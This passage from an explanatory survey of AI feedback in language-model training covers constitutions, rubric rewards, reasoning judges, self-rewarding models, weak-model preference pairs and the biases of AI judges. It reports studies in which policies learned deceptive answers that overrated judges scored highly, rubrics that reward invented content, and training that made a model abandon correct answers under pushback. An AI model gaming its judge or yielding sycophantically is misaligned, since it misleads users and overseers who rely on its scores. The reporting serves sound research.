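Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles ad hoc and expected later versions to involve more people. Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic released this constitution on 21 January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Anthropic's model Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers, so a version of constitutional AI feedback remains in use.

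Anthropic argues that giving reasons helps because rules can work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. An AI labeller faces such situations when it has to compare answers to prompts that no principle mentions. However, a labeller with more room for judgement is harder to predict. An outsider could guess fairly well how a model would apply "choose the less harmful answer", but would find it harder to guess how it would weigh several pages of reasons.

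OpenAI takes a related approach, which it calls deliberative alignment. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained reasoning models such as o1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to refer to its written safety policies.

A labeller can learn from a specification what the developer values, but still needs factual knowledge to apply it. For example, a principle in favour of honest medical answers doesn't help a labeller work out whether two medicines are safe together. Specifications are therefore most useful where annotators would disagree about what a good answer is, and they help least when nobody involved knows the relevant fact.

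### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics for individual prompts make the standard even more specific. Lambert says their use in training grew in late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. He considers the method established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

The instructions he reprints for science rubrics ask for 7 to 20 weighted criteria per question. Ordinary criteria get 1 to 5 points, and common mistakes get −1 or −2. A simple way to turn the marks into a reward is to add up the points and divide by the maximum. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 1, and a penalty of 2 for a common mistake. An answer that meets the first and last criteria but makes the mistake scores (5 + 1 − 2)/9, or about 44%. The model that marks the answer no longer has to judge its overall quality, only whether it contains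 particular things.

Omissions from the rubric then affect the reward. In another of Lambert's examples, the prompt is a request for five obscure artefacts to show in an exhibition about ancient mysteries. The ten criteria require exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, a description of each one's significance and an engaging style. None requires the artefacts to be obscure or the judge to check that they exist, and accuracy appears only in a criterion about communicating information clearly. An answer with five famous objects could get full marks, and so could one with five invented objects if the judge didn't realise they were invented.

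### Judges that reason before scoring

Many AI labellers now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, as Lee and colleagues' labellers did in a simpler form. Lambert says developers generally no longer need to train their own judge unless the task depends on private information, because the leading models are already trained extensively as judges.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether the reasoning improves the policy as well as the judge's test scores. They worked at Meta and Yale and used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score at once. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then practised with the reward

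reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81,

so that missing by three points still earned 0.89 and missing by nine earned nothing.

After this training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they had very different effects when used to reward a policy. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges kept gaining reward from those judges while their scores from the gold judge fell, the same pattern that Leo Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. Policies trained with the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced policies with higher gold scores than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion did. Giving the non-reasoning judges detailed rubrics written by the gold judge did not close the gap.

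But the gold judge was a model, and the policies had achieved their high scores by learning to produce deceptive answers that it overrated. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also overrated them. The reasoning judges therefore reproduced the gold judge's preferences more closely, including its weaknesses. The result is strong evidence that judges can differ in ways a fixed test doesn't detect, but much weaker evidence that reasoning judges lead to answers people would prefer.

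Reasoning also makes AI feedback more expensive. The researchers trained each policy on 32 graphics processors and ran its reasoning judge on another 32, for about 120 hours. The price of less than a cent per label doesn't apply to this kind of training, in which the judge can need at least as much computing power as the policy.

### What developers disclose about current models

Anthropic's published documents show that it uses preferences from both people and models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, paid workers help to improve the company's models by selecting preferred answers, among other tasks. The card's description of training names the constitution as the source of the values Anthropic aims for, but doesn't give the share of labels that come from people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement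 learning among its text types, but the list doesn't identify who supplied the preferences. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the constitution's openness but criticises it for giving little information about how Anthropic uses it in training.

Lambert reports that Nvidia also uses both human preferences from Scale AI and feedback from language models to train its Nemotron models. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels later.

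His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. In the terms used for annotators A and B, people make more random errors and models make more systematic ones. But the rule understates human bias on hard questions, where the crowd workers who trusted assertive answers and the readers who approved invented evidence also made systematic errors.

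Lambert describes later research in which the best results came from sending selected difficult pairs to people and the rest to an AI labeller. This makes sense when people can judge the pairs that the model finds difficult. If people can't judge them either, the developer pays more for human labels that may be no more accurate than the AI's.

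## Whether AI feedback needs a stronger model behind it

AI labels can improve a policy in two ways. They can pass on ability from a stronger model, as when GPT-4 marks down a small model's answer for a factual error. They can also draw out ability the policy already has. For example, a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of three may solve it more often if the labels favour its successful attempts. A developer who already has the most capable model has no stronger labeller, so she has to rely on the second way.

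### When the labeller also writes the demonstrations

By early 2024, many open models had been trained first to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the labels helped mainly because the demonstrator, the model that wrote the answers, was weak. To test this, they trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families on prompts from ShareGPT. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude wrote the demonstrations, and GPT-4 or Claude labelled the response pairs.

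Each policy that received feedback first imitated demonstrations for 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on labelled pairs for the other 90%. Llama 7B did hardly any better when it imitated all the demonstrations, so 10% was enough for the imitation step. The comparison policies imitated answers to every prompt and received no feedback. An AI judge then compared each policy's answers with those of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval.

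For models first trained on GPT-3.5 demonstrations, AI feedback often raised the win rate by more than ten points. But models trained only to imitate the labeller's own answers did as well or better, whichever base model they started from. When the labeller also wrote the demonstrations, adding AI feedback brought little or no gain.

The labeller and the AI judge were the same model, using the same instructions. This should have helped the policies trained on feedback, because their training targeted the preferences that the test measured. It may also have helped the policies trained to imitate GPT-4, because GPT-4 rates answers higher when they resemble its own. A judge unrelated to the labeller would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

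In every run, the labeller was much stronger than the policy, so the experiment doesn't show what a labeller no stronger than the policy can achieve. It suggests that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback was ability passed on from GPT-4 or Claude, which a policy can gain more simply by imitating their outputs.

Sharma and colleagues used a simulation with 100 possible answers to explain why imitating a strong model can work better than learning from preference labels. The strong model's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the policy's on the 40th. One copy of the policy imitated 500,000 of the strong model's answers, while another learned from 500,000 pairs of its own answers, labelled by true quality. The labels improved the second copy, but it remained well below the first because labels can only reinforce answers the policy already writes sometimes. The second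 copy might have overtaken the first if some of its answers had been above the 80th percentile.

Another test suggests that the policy's existing ability matters, because the win rate depended much more on which model was trained than on which model's answers were in the pairs. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs that included its own answers and 68.5% with pairs that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

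Sharma and colleagues don't extend their finding to human feedback. People may lack the time or knowledge to write excellent demonstrations yet still recognise a better answer, so their preference labels can be better than their demonstrations. A language model, by contrast, may need more computing power to compare two long answers than to write one.

### Models that label their own answers

Lee and colleagues' small labeller had already improved the summaries of a policy its own size. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model write answers and label them over several rounds. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A model had written these judgements, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had.

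The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five, three times. The researchers averaged the scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The improved model then labelled a new set of answers for another round.

| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
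|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-labelling | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model got better at both writing and judging, but most of its improvement in judging came from the 1,630 judging examples, which drew on human judgements. Without them, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-labelling raised it by another 3.0.

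Length may explain part of the rise in win rate, since the answers more than doubled in length and the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer ones. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, but people may favour longer answers too.

The improvement was small in mathematics and reasoning, and over the two rounds accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

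Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of self-labelling and expected the gains to level off. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on AI-judged pairs had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.3% after one round, 21.8% after two and 16.9% after three. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the drop. Another possible cause is that the policy improves while its judging doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, which aims to address this problem by having the model also judge its own judgements and train on the better ones.

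### What a model can learn from its own judgement

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from itself. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains it as "sharpening", in which training draws out knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably use. The simplest version rewards each answer with the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

r(answer) = log π(answer).

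With a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy for this reward is proportional to π raised to the power 1 + 1/τ. Suppose τ is 1 and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and two wrong answers 30% each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the correct answer to 47%. It reaches 61% after a second round and 83% after a third. But if the answer that starts at 40% is wrong, it rises in the same way, and a correct answer that starts at 30% falls to 8% after three rounds.

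*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses many rounds of training with this reward. It proves, under certain assumptions, that the effect of a poor starting model, meaning one that spreads its probability thinly over many answers, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. In this analysis, a round fails on a prompt if the new model gives its most probable answer a probability of one half or less. The guarantee therefore concerns consistency, and a model could meet it by becoming certain of wrong answers. *Position* (2026) likewise treats self-judged AI feedback as a way of making a model's answers consistent with its own evaluations.

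Written judgements, like those in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, can do more than sharpen the model, because they don't have to follow its probabilities. They can help when the model is better at checking answers than producing them, but they should stop helping once it can't detect its remaining mistakes.

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared labellers for DPO on GSM8K. A strong judge raised accuracy by 7.7 points, the policy's own judgements raised it by 1.5, and random labels lowered it by 0.1. The self-judge's scores had a slight negative correlation with the strong judge's, so training on its full ranking of answers, rather than just the best and worst, cut accuracy from about 68% to 55%. But when Qwen3-1.7B was the policy, its own labels led to 84.1% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for a 30-billion-parameter labeller. How well self-labelling works evidently depends on how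 well the model judges.

### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used no labeller. They paired answers from a small model with answers from an even smaller one and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They hypothesised that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could write a better answer than either.

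An experiment with bold headings illustrated the idea. Llama-3.2-3B originally used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs taught the model to use more headings but not how many to use.

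The main experiment trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model from Ai2 that had not yet had preference training. The table compares the policy's scores with those of the model that wrote the chosen answers. The averages cover eleven tests.

| Source of the pairs | Average, chosen model | Average, trained policy | GSM8K, chosen model | GSM8K, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
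| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, labelled by GPT-4o | Several | 63.0 | Several | 84.2 |

The best of the weak pairs matched the Tülu 3 data, whose GPT-4o labels alone cost about $10,000. However, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly better than the policy overall and twice as accurate on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1% against 31.2%), so some of the gain may come from its greater mathematical ability. The smaller Qwen pair gives clearer evidence on GSM8K, where the policy improved from 76.0% to 79.8% even though the chosen answers came from a model that solved only 66.2% of the problems.

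Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. A larger difference in quality between the paired models led to a better policy, but the benefit levelled off at a difference of about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pairing the largest model with either of the two next in size made the policy worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs, which may be harmful when both are better than anything the policy produces.

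They prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model's parameters form a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle to the correct direction. If θ_c is the direction of the better of the two models and θ_r that of the worse, training moves the policy along

θ_c − θ_r.

The better model points closer to the correct direction, so the difference between the two models always has a component that helps the policy. It also contains noise from the two models' errors, which harms the policy if it lines up with the policy's own errors. That is unlikely when the errors are random and there are many dimensions. For a policy with 80% accuracy and two models with 70% and 60%, just over 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of random pairs of models to improve the policy.

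Real models train on similar data, so their errors aren't random. Errors that both models share cancel out in the subtraction, and in this setting training on the pairs neither adds nor removes them. The policy learns whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one, including undesirable behaviour.

The method also relies on outside knowledge of which model is better. Developers know this for Qwen models because the larger ones are more accurate on tests with answer keys, and choosing the larger model's response matched GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of pairs. On a task that nobody can score, they would have to assume that the larger model is still better.

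### What the larger model's answers also teach

Ai2 used this method for *Olmo 3* (2025), pairing answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. Training Olmo's reasoning model further to imitate the 32B answers made it worse. After DPO on the pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 57.6% to 62.7%. This supports the idea that a model can learn from the contrast between answers, but it doesn't show that a model can learn this way from weaker models alone, since even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 67.8% on the same test.

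Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the same stage of training made Olmo more sycophantic. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model could answer correctly, then told each model that it was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. After DPO on only the Qwen pairs, the rate was 35%. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

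Almost none of the training conversations contained a user correcting the model, and the few that did showed no sycophancy. But Qwen3 32B gave in to corrections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 policies trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the policy's sycophancy. The policy apparently learned the difference between the two models from answers that looked harmless.

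Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied the same problem for writing style. Suppose the larger model uses a stylistic feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller model uses it in a share p_r. Someone who guessed the label from that feature alone would be right with probability

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from bullet points which model wrote an answer is right 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't change this figure, just as more labels from annotator B don't remove his errors. For one pair of models, a classifier could tell chosen from rejected mathematics answers almost perfectly by their formatting.

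Curci and colleagues then trained OLMo2-1B on different preference data for the same prompts. Training on answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised its average score by 4.8 points, while training on pairs from only two models lowered it by 0.1 on average. In a test with four other policies, three scored higher when trained on answers from nine models without a judge than on single pairs, though they gained much less than with the judge's labels.

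These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose weak pairs matched judge-labelled data on the larger OLMo-2-7B as well as on Tülu 3. The cause of the difference is unclear, but it probably isn't policy size, because Curci and colleagues also trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and pairs from only two models fell short there too.

### Letting each generation label for the next

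If a model can usefully label answers for a policy as able as itself, developers could have each new model label answers for its successor. People would write the specification that the models follow and check a sample of the results. Burns and colleagues tested a related chain of supervision through models of intermediate size.

The proposal depends on four premises:

1. The current model's labels can make its successor a competent judge.
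2. The successor uses its greater ability when it judges.
3. Its labels improve a policy as able as itself.
4. Labelling errors don't grow from one generation to the next.

Training a competent judge seems feasible for everyday questions, since Yuan and colleagues needed only 1,630 examples. But those examples had to agree with human rankings, so they don't show how to train a judge for answers that people can't rank.

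A more capable successor won't necessarily be a better judge. It learns what counts as a good answer partly from its predecessor's labels, and it may learn to predict the predecessor's mistakes instead of using its own knowledge. Yuan and colleagues' experiment can't settle this, because every round used the same 70-billion-parameter model. A successor with a stronger base model might improve more, or it might reproduce its predecessor's mistakes more accurately.

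AI preference labels can improve a policy that is as capable as the model providing them, but this depends on the task. The labels helped with writing summaries and following general instructions, but much less reliably with mathematics. This unreliability matters less for problems whose answers a program can check than for open-ended scientific or medical questions.

The growth of errors is the hardest premise to assess. Systematic errors, unlike random slips, can pass from one generation to the next. Suppose generation t mislabels b_t percent of hard pairs because it favours confident answers. If its successor inherits this error multiplied by a factor ρ and adds ε percentage points of its own, then

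b_(t+1) = ρ · b_t + ε.

If the error rate starts at zero and ε = 2, it never exceeds 4% when ρ is 0.5. After ten generations, it reaches 20% when ρ is 1 and 32% when ρ is 1.1. A small error is therefore harmless in the long run only if training reduces it in each generation.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. In its experiments, a model was given a trait, and successive versions were then trained on text from earlier ones. The trait usually stayed the same or faded. When it grew, the model often also began to produce repetitive fragments, which a developer would notice. With DPO, the trait did not grow when every round started from the original model. A developer who trains each generation from a new base model might get a similar benefit.

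Other evidence, however, suggests that repeated training can strengthen a trait. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that political bias intensified over repeated rounds even without such a breakdown, and that self-rewarding models increasingly favoured their own answers. *Iterative Finetuning* itself warns that a trait can easily grow if developers keep training on feedback that rewards it, as the labels in the proposal could. Preference pairs can also make a trait stronger than it is in either answer, as happened with the bold headings, so ρ could be greater than 1.

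Human checks would catch a growing error only if people could see it. Blank and colleagues found no obvious sycophancy in Olmo's training pairs, and removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious ones had little effect. They measured the problem by testing the trained model on questions with known answers. A developer could run a similar test on each generation and go back to an earlier model if the error rate rose. For medical questions without an answer key, the developer would need experts or evidence of patient outcomes, because comparing successive models would not reveal an error they share.

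## The errors of AI judges

A developer without gold labels could ask a capable model which answers are correct and treat its judgements as the truth. Many tests of chat models already work this way, and an AI labeller does the same job during training. This is safe if the judge rarely makes mistakes, or if its mistakes are at least unrelated to those of the model it judges, but there are reasons to doubt both conditions.

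### What judges favour when answers are equally good

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Some pairs had the same content, but one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In other pairs, one answer was an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, or the two answers were identical. The bias score for each kind of pair is

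bias = P(judge prefers the suspected favourite) − P(judge prefers the other answer).

A judge that picks the formatted answer in 80% of pairs, picks the plain one in 10% and declares a tie in the rest scores 0.70.

| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
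| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Three of the five judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, though by a margin of only six verdicts in 50 pairs. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a mistake. To check this, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the same pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are a small sample, but the difference is large.

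Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges, partly because a judge that notices the two answers are identical can declare a tie. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made fifteen judges choose one answer from every pair, and several strongly preferred one position. They estimated that, when two answers seemed equally good, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the first about 81% of the time and DeepSeek-chat would choose the second about 92% of the time. A preference label also forces a choice, so it is still worth showing the labeller each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did.

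These biases matter most when the judge can't detect a difference in quality. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and made some of the answers wordier without adding content. Seven of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, identified all five of the best answers, though each judged only one to three sets. GPT-4o-mini, which strongly preferred wordy answers, identified 56% of the best answers. The strong judges could evidently distinguish the true statements from the false ones. A judge that can't determine whether two medicines are safe together has little except style on which to base its choice, like the lay annotator.

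### Judging without knowing the answer

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had AI judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The judge therefore rated the weaker model higher, and it probably approved many wrong answers from both.

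A judge can also be much better at marking one model's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with Youden's J:

J = share of correct answers approved + share of wrong answers rejected − 1.

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it marked Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it marked Gemma 3 12B, which is not clearly different from zero. A judge that scores 0.09 might approve 90% of the correct answers and 81% of the wrong ones. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large scored 0.52 when it marked Qwen and 0.40 when it marked Gemma.

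The evidence from law is less precise. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and they averaged below 40% on substance. When another model graded the exam papers, its grades differed substantially from the human assessments.

### Measuring shared mistakes

A judge that relies on its own knowledge is likely to approve a wrong answer if it would have given the same answer itself. To measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, Goel and colleagues developed CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

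CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7, or 49% of questions. Both would be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, which adds 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%.

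Now suppose the models are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and pick the same wrong option on 16 of those 20. They agree on 76 questions, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.50. If they had picked different wrong options on all 20, they would agree on only 60 questions and CAPA would be 0.17. An older measure, based only on whether each model was right or wrong, would give the same score in both cases. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models that pick different options don't count as disagreeing completely.

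Goel and colleagues compared nine judges' scores for 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Excluding a judge's own answers from a test, as some leaderboards do, therefore doesn't make the judge impartial. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores, though shared mistakes are a plausible mechanism.

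Similarity also affects what one model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had first learned each task from gold labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved less when its mistakes were more like its supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). The larger model also seems to have learned some of what its supervisor knew. The supervisor correctly answered some questions that the larger model got wrong even after training on gold labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger model got 42.2% of these questions right. This figure may overstate the transfer, since any two training runs would disagree on some questions.

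Judges and supervisors are therefore more useful when they differ from the model they judge or teach, but models appear to be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, even after correcting for chance. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests were multiple-choice, so the result may not hold for current models writing long answers. If it does, a stronger judge will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with the model it judges.

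### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model because of the data that model was trained on. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges often overrate a model trained on synthetic data if they are related to the model that generated the data. The judge and the generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

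In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the copies against each other.

The leakage score measures how much better each copy does when its own demonstrator is the judge. Suppose the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that. If the copy trained on Gemini's answers gains as much when Gemini judges, the leakage score for the pair is 20%.

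The scores ranged from −1.5% to 37.1%. They were high whenever Gemini was one of the two judges, with averages between 16.4% and 27.9%, but close to zero when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama. A low score doesn't prove that the judges were impartial. If GPT-4o and Llama liked the same style, each would also overrate the copy trained on the other's answers, and the score wouldn't reveal the bias. Without gold labels, the experiment also couldn't rule out that a high score reflected a real disagreement about quality.

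The students in this experiment learned by imitating answers, not from preference labels, but using GPT-4 to judge a model trained on UltraFeedback's labels carries a similar risk. Leakage was stronger in the smallest students, perhaps because they mainly picked up the generator's format. It also grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set.

### How many gold labels a judge can save

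If a judge's verdicts are biased, a developer can use a few gold labels to correct them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model answers correctly. She checks n randomly chosen answers against gold labels and has an AI judge mark a much larger number. Her corrected estimate is

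gold average on the checked answers + λ · (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the checked answers).

If the checked questions happen to be unusually easy, the judge's average on them will probably be high as well, and the second term removes some of that luck. The constant λ determines how much weight the judge's verdicts receive. With the best λ and an unlimited supply of verdicts, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of gold labels, so the judge is worth as much as multiplying that number by

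1 / (1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate does better when the answers are a random sample and each is scored as either right or wrong.

By their main theorem, ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the gold scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. The factor is then at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the gold labels.

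An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes ten mistakes when marking them. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, so half of the rejected answers are wrong. The variance of the gold scores is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the judge's verdicts are known, only the 20% of answers it rejected remain uncertain, and they contribute 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. So 1 − ρ² is 0.05/0.09, and the factor, its reciprocal, is 1.8. If the model and the judge both have accuracy b, the same calculation gives a factor of 2b, which approaches two only when the model is almost always right.

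Other judges that also make ten mistakes save less. The last column assumes that the developer would need 1,000 gold labels without a judge.

| The judge's ten mistakes | Agreement with gold | Factor | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten correct answers | 90% | 1.8 | 556 |
| Rejects five correct answers, approves five wrong ones | 90% | 1.25 | 803 |
| Approves all ten wrong answers | 90% | 1 | 1,000 |

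The last judge approves everything, so its verdicts are useless even though it agrees with the gold scores as often as the others do. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a judge reduces the number of labels needed.

The theorem assumes that marking answers is about as hard as producing them. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge with a tenth as many mistakes could reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of up to 20. A judge might be this accurate when the answers are easy to check, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helps somewhat, but this method of correction has a similar limit of two.

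In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. When Dorner and colleagues used leading models of the time to judge others on MMLU, the factor exceeded two only for models much weaker than the judge, such as the old Llama 2 7B. For models close to the judge's level, it was often well below two. It was also below two when GPT-4 replaced expert preferences on MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Earlier studies of the same correction rarely found a gain equivalent to more than 50% extra gold labels.

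### What carries over to training labels

The theorem is about measuring a model's average score without bias, and it doesn't limit how many human labels a developer can replace in training. Training can succeed with biased rewards if better answers still tend to score higher, and Lee and colleagues trained their summary policies without human preference labels. But the developer still has to evaluate the trained policy, and the theorem applies to that evaluation if the policy has become more accurate than the judge.

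How the judge's mistakes are distributed matters in training too. In a simulation on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a random wrong answer. The judge still ranked the models almost perfectly, because random errors average out.

A judge that is usually right can still rank a worse model above a better one if its errors are systematic. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A agrees with the judge on those 80 and on the 15 questions that both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B agrees with the judge on the 80 and on only five shared mistakes, so it scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the questions have two possible answers and both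 models correctly answer every question the judge does. Training that rewarded agreement with this judge would push model B towards the judge's mistakes.

Real models improve less neatly than this, but the effect also occurs in practice. When Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models on MMLU using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on that test, the order changed considerably.

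### When comparisons can reveal a judge's bias

One might hope to find a judge's biases by collecting enough of its preference labels and looking for patterns. Xu and colleagues show that for properties of the answers themselves, such as length, this can't work. They add two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + c · (x(A) − x(B)) + k).

Here q is the quality of an answer, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's preference for elaboration, and k is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

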